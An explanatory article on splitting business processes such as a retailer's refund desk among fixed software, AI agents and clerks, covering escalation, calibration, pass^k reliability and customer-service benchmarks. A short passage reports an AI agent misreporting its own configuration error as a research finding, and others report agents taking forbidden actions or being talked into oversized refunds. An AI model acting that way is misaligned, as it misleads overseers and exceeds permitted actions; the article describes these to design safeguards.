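# Dividing business tasks among software, AI agents and people, and deciding when an agent should hand over

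## What does it mean to divide a business process among software, AI agents and people?

A business process is a series of steps that an organisation repeats to turn a request into a result. Examples include settling an insurance claim, granting a loan and taking back goods at a shop. For most of the computer age, either software or a member of staff did each step. Language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text how to interpret and produce language, have added a third option. Dividing a process now means deciding which steps to give to ordinary software, a language model or people, and when the model should hand a case to a person.

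A step is the smallest part of a business process that a firm can assign separately to software, an AI agent or a person. Deterministic software follows rules written in advance and gives the same output for the same input. An AI agent is a language model that chooses its next actions and uses tools, such as a database search or a payment system, to reach a goal. A human-only step is one that a person decides and carries out, even if an agent could do it.

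In this invented example, an online retailer's refund desk receives 10,000 requests a month. One customer writes that a lamp arrived with a cracked base, attaches two photographs and asks for a refund. The desk's work has eight steps, the last of which is rarely needed.

| Step | What the desk has to do |
|---|---|
| Find the order | Match the message to a purchase in the sales records |
| Check the 30-day limit | Count the days and compare them with the limit |
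| Read the message and photographs | Work out what the customer reports and what the pictures show |
| Judge whether the damage claim is credible | Decide whether the story, the pictures and the product fit together |
| Compute the sum | Add up the price, the postage and any deduction |
| Pay | Send the money |
| Write the reply | Tell the customer the decision and the reason |
| Deal with a claim of injury | Respond to a report that the product hurt somebody |

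### Workflows and agents

A firm can bring a language model into this process in two different ways, usually called workflows and agents. These names come from *Building effective agents*, a guide that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2024. It defines workflows as "systems where LLMs and tools are orchestrated through predefined code paths" (LLMs are large language models), and agents as "systems where LLMs dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The word "agent" needed a definition because, as the programmer Simon Willison complained in *Building effective agents*, a blog post about the guide, most people who used the term assumed that everybody else shared their meaning. Others have adopted the guide's wording. For example, the documentation of the software framework Spring repeats both definitions almost word for word in its own *Building Effective Agents*.

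In a workflow, a programmer fixes the sequence of steps. The refund desk's code would look up the order, count the days, and send the message and photographs to a language model with a set question about the damage, always in that sequence. An agent would instead receive a set of tools and the goal of resolving the request. It might search by e-mail address if the customer had left out the order number, or ask for another photograph if the first was blurred. This freedom to choose its steps helps with requests that nobody foresaw. It also means that two identical requests can be handled differently, and that an early mistake, such as picking the wrong customer's order, can spoil everything after it. Anthropic warns of such compounding errors and of higher costs.

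Most real systems mix the two. In its Agent Framework documentation, Microsoft describes a range from a free-running agent to pure code, and asks developers to choose whether a model, code or a person should decide the outcome of each step. An agent can run the whole conversation with a customer while ordinary code makes the payment.

A single call to a language model inside a workflow is not an agent in this sense, because the model does not choose what happens next. But it raises much the same difficulty for dividing work, because no written rule guarantees that the answer is right. Somebody has to measure how often it is right and decide what to do with the doubtful cases.

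### Why the step and not the job

A refund clerk's job combines date arithmetic, reading, judgement and dealing with the occasional frightened customer, so asking whether AI can do the whole job has no useful answer. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) proposes looking at work from a "machine's-eye" view, as a series of tasks, and asking which of them a computer could perform. It gives the example of cash machines, which took over many of the bank teller's functions although they could neither verify a signature nor make polite conversation while counting out the notes.

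Their data on American jobs support this. The shift from tasks that computers do well to tasks they do badly could explain 60 per cent of the estimated growth in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations, which tracking job titles alone would have missed.

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports a similar finding for generative AI. It covers more than nine million American job postings from 2021 to 2025 and measures how exposed the work described in each one is to the technology. An occupation's exposure was not fixed. Job titles are still informative, because shifts in the mix of occupations accounted for most of the change in exposure that observed job characteristics could explain. But in junior jobs, the redesign of tasks within the job also contributed. Postings record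 what employers ask for, which may differ from what staff end up doing, so this is only supporting evidence.

A firm can also divide a process so finely that whoever makes a decision lacks the evidence for it. Whoever judges whether a damage claim is credible, for example, needs to see the photographs. If the retailer has a model read the claim and a clerk judge it, the clerk must get the photographs as well as the model's summary.

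### Routine work, and what language models changed

For about twenty years, the standard guide to which tasks a computer could do was the distinction Autor and colleagues drew between routine and nonroutine tasks. A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if people do not understand the rules well enough to write them as code. The distinction has little to do with difficulty. Reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque is easy for most adults, but it counted as nonroutine in 2003 because nobody could state the procedure. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had described this obstacle in 1966 when he wrote that people know more than they can tell.

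Four of the refund desk's steps are routine in this sense: finding the order (if the customer gives its number), checking the limit, computing the sum and paying. Reading the message and photographs, judging credibility and dealing with an injury are nonroutine. Writing the reply is in between, because a template works only for ordinary cases. A nonroutine step can become routine even without any advance in computing. Autor and colleagues borrowed Herbert Simon's observation that control over the environment is a substitute for flexibility. A retailer can apply this by replacing the free-text message with a form on which the customer picks the order and the type of damage from a list.

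Under the 2003 scheme, people kept the nonroutine steps, and computers helped by supplying information. Language models can take on some of these steps because they learn from examples, so nobody has to write the rules for recognising a cracked lamp base or an angry letter. Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, described the change as an inversion. Older computing executed rules almost faultlessly but could not acquire tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and cannot spell out, whereas AI acquires tacit knowledge well but does not stick to rules. He added, in February 2024, that AI was not trustworthy with facts and numbers, though models have since become far better at both. Programs and models still differ in kind, because a program for the 30-day limit gives the same answer every time by construction, while the retailer has to measure how reliably a model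 answers the same question.

The old test still works for software. If somebody can write the rules for a step, a program can do it. But the test no longer identifies the steps that need a person, so *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (2025) calls the two-way split insufficient and argues for describing tasks along several dimensions, including domain knowledge and complexity.

Economists disagree about how much practised judgement the models have absorbed. In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026) start from nearly the opposite premise to Autor's, that generative AI makes codified knowledge easy to obtain while judgement gained through practice stays with the worker. They compared American occupations with high and low exposure to AI, using earnings data from 2018 to June 2026. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the wage premium for an extra year of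 schooling fell in the exposed occupations by 0.55 log points (roughly, percentage points) relative to the others, from an initial 7.5. The premium for a year of experience rose by 0.26 log points among workers three years into their careers and fell by 0.12 among those with twenty-five years.

This fits the idea that early practice has gained value as book knowledge has lost it. However, it is weak evidence against Autor, because the model behind the estimates is built on the assumption that machines supply only codified knowledge, and years since leaving school are a rough measure of judgement. A trial on old claims, unlike a wage average, can settle whether an agent can judge a photograph of a lamp.

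### What people are for

Engineers were dividing work between people and machines long before offices had computers. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts (1951) and nine other psychologists listed what each did better. They thought people were better at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once.

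"Fitts's list" became the usual starting point for the subject. Later researchers criticised it heavily for treating people and machines as rivals to be scored against a fixed list of abilities, and for leaving out the organisation around them. Fitts's group had cautioned from the start that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do. The 1951 list assigned pattern perception to people, but it is now a large part of what the refund desk would want from a model.

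In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens treated automation as a matter of degree. They separated four kinds of function: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each to a different level, on a ten-level scale from a computer that offers no help to one that decides and acts alone. At the refund desk, software might fetch the order and send the money without human involvement, while a model only suggests whether to believe the claim. They also stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A clerk who used to see every request and now sees only the unusual ones has a different and probably harder job.

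"Keeping a human in the loop" can therefore mean several things:

- **Doing the work.** A clerk reads the claim and decides it.
- **Approving it.** The agent proposes a refund, and no money moves until a clerk agrees.
- **Taking exceptions.** The agent settles most claims alone, and a clerk decides those that it passes on.
- **Answering for the result.** A manager has to explain the decision to the customer or an auditor, and put it right if it was wrong, perhaps without ever having seen the case.

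One person may hold more than one of these roles, but a firm should know which it is paying for. Microsoft distinguishes two kinds of approval. In the first, the developer places a gate at a defined point in the process, and every case waits there for a person. In the second, a person is asked only when the model tries to use a particular tool. A gate before the "pay" step holds every refund case for the clerk. With approval on the payment tool, the clerk sees only the refunds that the agent attempts, not the ones it refuses.

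Approval is also the role most exposed to a weakness that Fitts and his colleagues described. They thought people monitored machines poorly, tending to get bored and inattentive when they had little to do for long periods, and recommended that machines check people instead. The foreword to their report acknowledged that readers might dispute this, and the group listed it as a hypothesis to test. A clerk who approves hundreds of sound refunds in a row may lose attention in a similar way, although the work differs from watching a radar screen.

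### Escalation and calibration

Escalation means handing a case from an agent to a person, who then decides it. Suppose the photograph shows a cracked lamp of a different model from the one ordered. The agent passes the claim, with the order and the pictures, to a clerk, who decides whether to pay. If the agent only asks the clerk which warehouse shipped the parcel and then carries on with the claim, it has not escalated. Anthropic describes agents that return to a person "for further information or judgement", which covers both questions and escalations.

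Some escalations follow a rule, such as sending every case that mentions an injury to a person. For the rest, the agent needs an estimate of how likely it is to be right, and the retailer needs to set a threshold below which the agent must hand over. That threshold depends on the cost of a mistake and the cost of a clerk's time, and it works only if the estimates roughly match how often the agent is right.

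Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a well-calibrated agent reports 90 per cent confidence on each of a hundred damage claims, it will be right about ninety of them. An agent that is right about only seventy is overconfident, and a retailer that lets it act alone above 85 per cent confidence will accept thirty wrong decisions instead of the ten it planned for.

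A well-calibrated agent can still be bad at telling easy claims from hard ones. If an agent is right on 60 claims in every hundred and reports 60 per cent confidence for each, it is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are useless for deciding which claims to escalate because they are all the same. The retailer needs confidence figures that match the agent's accuracy on average and also differ between easy and hard claims. To check this, it must run the agent on claims whose right answers it already knows, group the results by stated confidence, and count how many in each group are right.

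## Which steps should be written as ordinary software?

A step suits ordinary software if it meets three conditions. Its inputs must be structured into defined fields, such as an order number, a date or a sum, somebody must be able to write down all the rules, including the exceptions, and the same case must always get the same answer. The first two conditions mean that a program can do the step. The third is a reason to insist on a program, because a customer who is refused a refund on day 31 can fairly object if the retailer refunded somebody else in the same position.

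Writing complete rules takes more work than it seems. "Refunds within 30 days" leaves open whether the period starts at purchase, dispatch or delivery, whether day 30 is included, and which time zone sets the deadline. An experienced clerk settles such points without noticing, but a programmer has to ask someone. A language model given only that sentence will pick an interpretation, and may pick a different one next time.

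At the invented refund desk, the test gives these results:

| Step | Structured inputs? | Complete rules? | Same answer essential? | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the order | If the customer gives its number | Yes | Yes | Software, with a model to pick out clues if the number is missing |
| Check the 30-day limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Software |
| Read the message and photographs | No | No | Desirable | Model |
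| Judge whether the damage claim is credible | No | No | Desirable | Agent or person |
| Compute the sum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Software |
| Pay | Yes | Yes | Yes | Software |
| Write the reply | Partly | For ordinary cases | For the decision and the sum | Template, or a model for unusual cases |
| Deal with a claim of injury | No | No | No | Person |

Judging credibility is the hardest of these steps to assign. Customers deserve equal treatment, which favours a fixed rule, but nobody can write a rule for what makes a story believable. The retailer could use a cruder rule, such as paying every damage claim below a fixed value, which would be consistent but easy to exploit. Otherwise, it has to keep relying on judgement and measure how good that judgement is.

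### Decision tables and robotic process automation

Programmers often write business rules as a decision table, in which each row gives a combination of conditions and the outcome that follows. With two yes-or-no conditions (is the request inside the limit, and has the desk accepted the damage claim?), the table has four rows, and a manager can check them all. Each added condition doubles the number of combinations, so ten conditions produce 1,024. That is too many to fill in by hand, so staff write rows that cover groups of cases and add a final row for everything else. The final row should send the case to a clerk, because whoever wrote the table did not anticipate it.

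Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that operates other programs through their screens, clicking buttons and filling in forms. Firms use it when an old system has no direct way for other programs to connect. If the retailer's courier reports lost parcels only on a web page, an RPA script can log in and copy the status. The script follows fixed rules, but it can break whenever the courier redesigns the page.

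### Three ways to combine code and models

**Code can apply rules to facts that a model extracts.** *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to an American health insurer for a diabetes and weight-loss drug. A language model extracts four fields from the patient's notes: whether the patient has type 2 diabetes, a blood-sugar reading, the body mass index, and whether the treatments the insurer requires patients to try first have failed. If the blood-sugar reading is implausible, code sends the case to a person. Otherwise, it approves the drug for patients with diabetes, and for those with a body mass index of at least 30 whose earlier treatment failed. It denies the other requests and records which version of the rules it applied.

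The same team tested this design on 5,680 invoices, using Claude Opus 4.5. Fixed text patterns extracted only 20.3 per cent of the key fields correctly. Code that called the model to read the fields extracted 80.0 per cent correctly, as did the model alone. On the individual lines of an invoice, the combination scored 80.4 per cent and the model alone 74.5. The code did not correct the one key field in five that the model got wrong, because code can reject an impossible date but cannot detect a plausible one that the model misread.

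**An agent proposes an action, and code permits or refuses it.** AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, documentation from Amazon's cloud-computing business, uses a refund tool as its example. A rule allows refunds of less than $500 when the user is an employee called John. The system refuses any action that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it. If a customer talks the agent into attempting a $900 refund, the system refuses it. The rules are stored outside the agent's code, as AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) explains, so a compliance team can change them without changing the agent.

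Code applies a rule consistently even when the rule is wrong. For example, the documentation states the requirement as "$500 or less", but its rule permits only amounts below $500, so the system would reject every refund of exactly $500.

Some policies also depend on what happened earlier in the conversation. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote the policies of a shop, an airline and a telephone company as 45 rules covering 43 tools. The retail rules check that the order belongs to the customer and that the customer has confirmed this exact exchange. The rules check trusted records, so the agent cannot satisfy them just by saying that the customer agreed. The team tested five fairly small Qwen models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions without the rules and none with them. Task success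 was 72.7 per cent without the rules. With the rules, it was 70.9 per cent when the agent received a reason for each refusal, which was not a statistically significant difference, and 68.9 per cent when it received no reason.

Checks can also block legitimate work. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) added an existing set of code checks to a GPT 5.4 agent on 50 airline tasks from the same benchmark. Success on tasks where the agent had to refuse a change rose from 86.5 to 96.9 per cent, but success on changes that the policy allowed fell from 43.3 to 21.2 per cent. The share of allowed changes that the agent completed in all four attempts was 19.2 per cent with or without the checks. The checks had therefore mostly removed successes that were already unreliable, though customers would still miss out on changes that the policy allowed.

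**A model can write a program once, and the program then runs without the model.** Trooskens and colleagues tested this on 400 tasks that required choosing the right software function and filling in its details. The generated programs were correct in 384 cases, and the other 16 failed tests before deployment. A program typically answered in 4.5 milliseconds, against about two seconds for the model. By the team's count, the model processed about as much text to write a program as it would have to handle 17 uses directly. Five of the nine authors work at the company XY.AI Labs. The tests relied on known right answers, so a retailer would need a set of old, settled cases to do the same.

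Software can also be developed from the record of an agent's work. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft's Azure cloud business in which agents investigate network faults and software turns repeatedly successful approaches into fixed procedures. Before a procedure can run without a model, it needs at least 50 successful runs in a mixed form that still uses one, 99 per cent consistency in the model's classifications, and a human review of the logic. Over eight months, the share of incidents handled by fixed procedures rose from zero to about 45 per cent. The agent cost per incident fell by more than 70 per cent while the volume of incidents doubled. There was no comparison group, so other changes may account for part of the saving.

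### One refund through a mixed design

The customer with the cracked lamp writes in and gives an order number. The retailer's system could combine these designs as follows.

1. Code finds the order and confirms that it belongs to this customer.
2. Code counts the days since delivery and finds the request inside the limit.
3. A model reads the message and both photographs and fills in a short form: the type of damage, the product visible, and whether anybody was hurt. Code rejects any value that is not on its list, and a "yes" to injury sends the case straight to a clerk.
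4. An agent compares the story, the pictures and the product. It may ask for another photograph, and it ends by accepting the claim, rejecting it or handing it to a clerk.
5. Code computes the sum from the sales record. The agent never supplies the figure.
6. The agent requests payment. Code checks that the desk has not already refunded this order and that the sum matches its own calculation, and then pays.
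7. Code puts the decision and the sum into a template, and a model adds a sentence about the lamp.

Code controls the money at every step, but the system can still pay a false claim. If the model mistakes a shadow for a crack and the agent accepts that result, the claim will pass every later check.

### What the software companies advise

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, bases its decision guide on "orchestration density", its measure of how much reasoning a process needs. It has three factors, which a designer considers in order. Execution path is how far the designer can lay out the process in advance. Goal complexity is how many outcomes and decisions the process must resolve while running. Modality mix is the range of inputs and outputs, from database fields to live speech.

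A companion article, Salesforce's *Apply the Orchestration Density Framework to Your Next Automation Decision*, turns these into three questions: can you draw every branch, can you write the rule, and is there unstructured data? A price quotation with hundreds of discount rules still belongs in ordinary software, because every decision follows a rule. An agent may interview a customer who is unsure what to buy, but ordinary software should then calculate the price.

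IBM warns that agents "approximate" and "do not execute". It argues that a rule written into a model's instructions only makes the right behaviour more likely, and that each added rule weakens the others. It says leading models are 70 to 80 per cent accurate when several constraints apply at once, but does not name the models or the test. Microsoft recommends fixed workflows where the order of steps must be guaranteed, and advises trying simpler arrangements first.

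The advice from Pega, which sells software for managing business cases, comes from a practitioner's post on its forum and is not company policy. *The Practitioner's Decision* recommends rules when the inputs settle the outcome, a statistical model trained on past results when the outcome is uncertain but measurable, as with fraud, and generative AI for the rest. The other guides don't include the statistical model, which would suit the refund desk because it could score claims against past frauds before any agent reads them. The post estimates, without giving data, that 70 to 80 per cent of most processes is deterministic, but in its own example, an insurance claim, only three of the seven steps are.

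All four favour code for steps with fixed rules and models for interpreting free text. They disagree with some of the AI developers about large rule sets. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists rule sets that have become too unwieldy to maintain as a reason to use an agent, and gives refund approval as an example of a suitable decision. Salesforce would answer that even a large set of fixed rules belongs in code. The choice depends largely on why the rules are hard to maintain. If there are simply a lot of them, moving them into a model's instructions still leaves them to be maintained and makes it less certain that they will be followed. If staff keep adding exceptions because the decision was always a judgement, the rules were never complete and the step fails the test for ordinary software.

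Published advice also differs on where to start. Salesforce tells designers to begin with the least reasoning that will do the job. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) recommends trying a single agent first and adding fixed stages only where it falls short. The two disagree less than they seem to, since Anthropic is mainly discussing how to divide work among models, and it too prefers deterministic tools for checks those tools can already perform.

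Each of these companies sells what it recommends. Salesforce, IBM and Pega sell workflow software as well as agents, and OpenAI and Anthropic earn money when customers call their models. None of the guides reports a trial comparing its method with another, so they are more useful as lists of questions than as evidence.

### Scripts and agents on the same task

Two studies have run conventional automation and AI agents side by side. *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) compared the RPA program UiPath with an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and worked from screenshots. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared a script with an agent at fetching breast-scan reports from a laboratory's web portal for a doctor in Brazil. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small and cheap model.

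| Study and task | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Průcha and colleagues: watch a share price | 10 of 10 runs, 54 seconds | 9 of 10 runs, 110 seconds |
| Průcha and colleagues: copy data from four invoices | 10 of 10 runs, 20 seconds | 6 of 10 runs, 203 seconds |
| Schulz and colleagues: fetch scan reports | 98.9% of decisions right, 16 seconds per patient, $0.03 per report | 96.5% right, 207 seconds per patient, $0.19 per report |

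The scripts were faster on every task. The evidence on reliability is weaker, because the differences that Průcha and colleagues found over ten runs each were not statistically significant. The agent failed a third task, copying a spreadsheet into a web form, because its software froze, and they tried it only once. But the agent was much quicker to set up. Writing the invoice script took about 240 minutes, including time learning to use text recognition, while writing the agent's instructions took about 15. One developer built each version once, so these times are rough, but they suggest that an agent may be worth having for a small job that seldom runs.

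Schulz and colleagues processed the records of 69 patients twice, a week apart. Out of 456 decisions about whether to download a document, the script made 5 mistakes and the agent made 16. The script's mistakes all came from reading the wrong part of the page, and they stopped once the team corrected the code. The agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, and the team could not explain why. The agent also relied on ordinary code to filter the scans and save the files. Both studies used models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the error rates are weak evidence of how well the best agents of late 2026 perform.

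### The case for code first

The best argument for starting with code is that somebody can find the line behind a fault like the script's, correct it and expect the correction to hold. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) makes the same point about programs that models write: an analyst can read, test and correct the code, but a bare answer gives them nothing to inspect. If a customer disputes a refusal, the retailer can show which rule applied. An agent also leaves a record, but Salesforce concedes that interpreting one takes expertise. Running the agent again may not reproduce the decision. In the function-calling test by Trooskens and colleagues, the compiled programs gave reproducible results every time, while the model did so 95 per cent of the time, even at the setting meant to minimise variation.

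Speed matters most in long processes, because an agent pauses to reason before each action. *Separating Intelligence from Execution* (2026) describes a 67-step job on a cluster of servers that a workflow engine finished in under 45 seconds. With an agent directing each step, the same job would take an estimated 30 to 60 minutes, a figure the paper calculated from typical response times rather than measured. A few extra minutes would hardly matter for a refund that a customer expects within a day.

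### The case against

Rules cover the cases their writers imagined. Suppose the lamp was a present and the recipient asks for the refund. The rule that an order must belong to the customer will block the request, although a clerk would see at once what had happened. An agent could recognise the situation and ask for the buyer's name, but it can help only if the code allows a next step, such as passing the case to a clerk.

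Scripts that work through screens can also break when the layout or format they rely on changes. Malik reports that an update at Azure changed the format of a command's output and broke a fixed procedure. The system switched back to a version in which a model read the output, then restored the fixed procedure after a series of clean runs. This is a single incident, and the side-by-side studies provide little evidence of how often an agent would cope better, because neither changed a screen without warning. The laboratory's portal kept the same layout throughout. In the web-form task, the fields moved every round. The agent found them before it froze, but the script also succeeded ten times out of ten because its author knew they would move. Where a system offers a direct connection, using it avoids most of the problem.

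The remaining objection is that a workflow built around a weak model can hold back a stronger one. Suppose the retailer's early model handled photographs badly, so the retailer had one call describe the pictures in words and another judge the claim from the description. A later model might judge the photographs well, but the call that judges the claim would still receive only the description. Measuring a single agent first, as Anthropic advises, guards against this by showing whether the extra stages still help.

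Kang and colleagues found that a map of the required procedure can help or hinder the same agent, depending on which model follows it. When they put the map into the GPT 5.4 agent's own instructions, the share of 40 retail tasks it completed in all four attempts fell from 57.5 to 35 per cent. When a separate model tracked progress through the map and gave the agent its next step, the share rose to 72.5 per cent. On the full set of 114 retail tasks the tracker made little difference (61.4 per cent against 59.6), but on telephone-company tasks, where the order of steps matters more, it raised the share from 19.3 to 61.4 per cent.

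They did not test a stronger model in a structure designed for a weaker one, so this supports the objection only indirectly. The retailer can run that test whenever it changes models, by trying the new one on old claims with and without the intermediate stages. The date check, the sum and the limits on payment can stay in code when the model changes, because they were not added to make up for a weak model.

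## Which steps can an AI agent be relied on to do?

Once ordinary software handles the refund desk's fixed rules, a language model could still help read the message and photographs, judge whether the damage claim is credible, and word the reply. Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether the retailer can rely on an agent for these steps. Suppose that two agents each decide 90 per cent of damage claims correctly. The first gets every glassware claim wrong, which is a tenth of the total, and every other claim right. The second has a 90 per cent chance of being right about any claim. The retailer can send glassware claims to a clerk and trust the first agent with the rest, but it can't do the same with the second agent because any claim could be one that the agent gets wrong.

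### Succeeding every time

The measure pass^k distinguishes the two agents. It is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed it for customer service and contrasted it with pass@k, an older measure from programming, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k makes sense when a developer can test ten versions of a program and keep one that works, but a customer gets only one decision.

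To estimate either measure, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. With C(n, k) standing for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, the formulas for one task are:

- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in four out of five runs of a task, there are ten possible pairs of runs. Six of them contain only successes, so pass^2 for that task is 60 per cent. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 100 per cent. The tester then averages each measure over all tasks.

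For the two agents at the refund desk, the measures come out as follows:

| Agent | Average accuracy | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong about glassware, otherwise always right | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Right nine times in ten on every claim | 90% | 43% | Almost 100% |

Either agent would make 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 claims. Pass^k also gives a sign of whether the retailer could know in advance where to look for them.

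Real agents fall between these extremes. In June 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61 per cent of Yao and colleagues' retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task eight times running, was about 25 per cent. With the same 61 per cent chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2 per cent. It must therefore have been dependable on some tasks and much less so on others.

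Later models are far more accurate, but their consistency has improved less. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on airline customer service and general research tasks, running each model five times on each task. They scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that the agent solves half the time scores 0, and one that it solves four times in five scores only 0.36. A task that it always solves scores 1, but so does one that it always fails, so the score means little without the accuracy figure. Consistency was modest even among the newest models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on it. The models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the same instructions were worded differently.

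### How errors add up

Most requests need several steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. If an agent carries out eight steps, as many as the refund desk has, and gets each right 98 per cent of the time, it gets all eight right about 85 per cent of the time (0.98⁸), so nearly 1,500 out of 10,000 requests would contain a mistake. To get 98 per cent of requests entirely right, the agent would need about 99.75 per cent accuracy at each step.

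This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody catches any. If the agent failed on the same difficult 2 per cent of requests at every step, 98 per cent would still come out right. If no two mistakes fell on the same request, the figure would be 84 per cent, so 85 per cent is close to the worst case.

Checking each step can greatly reduce errors. Suppose each check catches four mistakes in five and the system corrects every one it catches. The error rate per step drops from 2 to 0.4 per cent, and about 97 per cent of requests come out right. But if each check also flagged 5 per cent of correct results as wrong, the checks would needlessly hold up about a third of requests at least once.

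Letting the agent try again helps only if its mistakes are random and there is a way to identify a right answer. An agent that always misjudges glassware will do so again on the second try. Giving the agent fewer steps is more reliable. The mixed design for the cracked lamp uses a model for only three steps. If it gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, it will get all three right about 94 per cent of the time, even without checks.

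An agent can also build on its own mistake without noticing it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Counting the empty answers before the analysis would have exposed the fault.

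### What makes a step suitable for an agent

An agent is worth using only when the language or documents in a step vary too much for fixed rules. Three other properties of a step limit the damage from the agent's mistakes: somebody can easily check the result, the firm can undo the action, and mistakes show quickly. The refund desk's three remaining steps differ in these properties.

| Step | Varied language or documents? | Cheap to check? | Can the retailer undo it? | Do mistakes show quickly? |
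|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message and photographs | Yes | Yes, a clerk can compare the form with the pictures | Yes, until the desk acts on it | Only if somebody checks |
| Judge whether the damage claim is credible | Yes | No, the truth is seldom available | A refusal easily, a payment with difficulty | Wrong refusals bring complaints, but wrong payments may never come to light |
| Write the reply | In unusual cases | Yes, code can compare the decision and the sum with the records | No, the retailer can only send a correction | Usually, because the customer writes back |

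Judging whether a customer is credible is the step least suited to an AI agent. Honest customers will complain if the agent refuses to pay them, but dishonest customers will not report that it paid them. A retailer that counted only complaints would therefore rate an agent highly even if it paid everyone.

Programming has nearly all the properties that make an agent reliable, which helps to explain why agents spread there early. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed teams that could check their coding agents' work within minutes using a compiler or tests. A team that automated requests for insurance approval learned of its agent's mistakes much later, through lost money or delays for patients.

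A firm can sometimes change these properties. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed let an agent read a live system and write a report but not alter anything. Others had it work in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and checked each change before it took effect. The retailer could similarly hold each payment for a day, so that a clerk who spots a mistake can still stop it.

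The accuracy a step needs also depends on whether a person sees the result before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it works without supervision. A clerk who reads each draft reply can put up with one bad draft in ten. If the replies went out unread, 1,000 customers a month would receive a bad one.

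### Tests of customer service

The most widely used tests for work like the refund desk's are τ-bench and its successors. An agent receives a written policy and a set of tools, and talks to a customer played by another language model. At the end, a program checks that the database is in the correct state and that the agent told the customer the necessary facts. An agent can still pass after breaking a rule, for instance by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

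Scores have risen steeply since 2024, when GPT-4o completed 61 per cent of the retail tasks and 35 per cent of the airline ones. In *J-tau* (October 2026), Yano, Hirako and colleagues reported results for a Japanese version that also covers technical support for a telephone company. They also ran several of the models on the English tasks. All figures below are percentages averaged over three attempts, so they don't show how often an agent would complete the same task on every attempt.

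| Model and language | Airline | Retail | Telephone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Japanese | 90.7 | 84.5 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Japanese | 84.7 | 83.0 | 90.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, English | 87.3 | 81.3 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, Japanese | 83.3 | 85.1 | 96.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, English | 86.7 | 88.9 | 98.5 |

Part of the remaining shortfall comes from flaws in the test. Yano and colleagues found that about 10 per cent of the English airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the simulated customer had no instruction about which payment card to use, so the agent could match the expected answer only by luck. They repaired these tasks in the Japanese version but not in the English one. GLM-5.2, a leading open model, failed 63 of 342 Japanese retail conversations. Yano and colleagues used a model to classify these failures by cause, and it attributed 23 to the agent, 36 to the simulated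 customer and 4 to the test. If that classification is right, the agent caused failures in about 7 per cent of conversations, compared with an overall failure rate of about 18 per cent.

Another flaw had the opposite effect. The original scoring inflated some results by leaving out attempts in which the agent repeatedly returned nothing or a garbled command. When Yano and colleagues counted these attempts as failures, the airline score of a very small model, Qwen3.5-4B, fell from 93.3 to 28.7 per cent. The correction made little difference to the strongest models, but a retailer considering a cheap model should ask how the tester scored empty or garbled answers.

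Rabanser and colleagues examined which rules the agents broke in 26 airline tasks. They excluded the other 24 of the original 50 because earlier research had found errors in them. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones. Across all models, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, according to a language model that reviewed the conversations. This is a good reason to have code calculate the amount, as the mixed design does.

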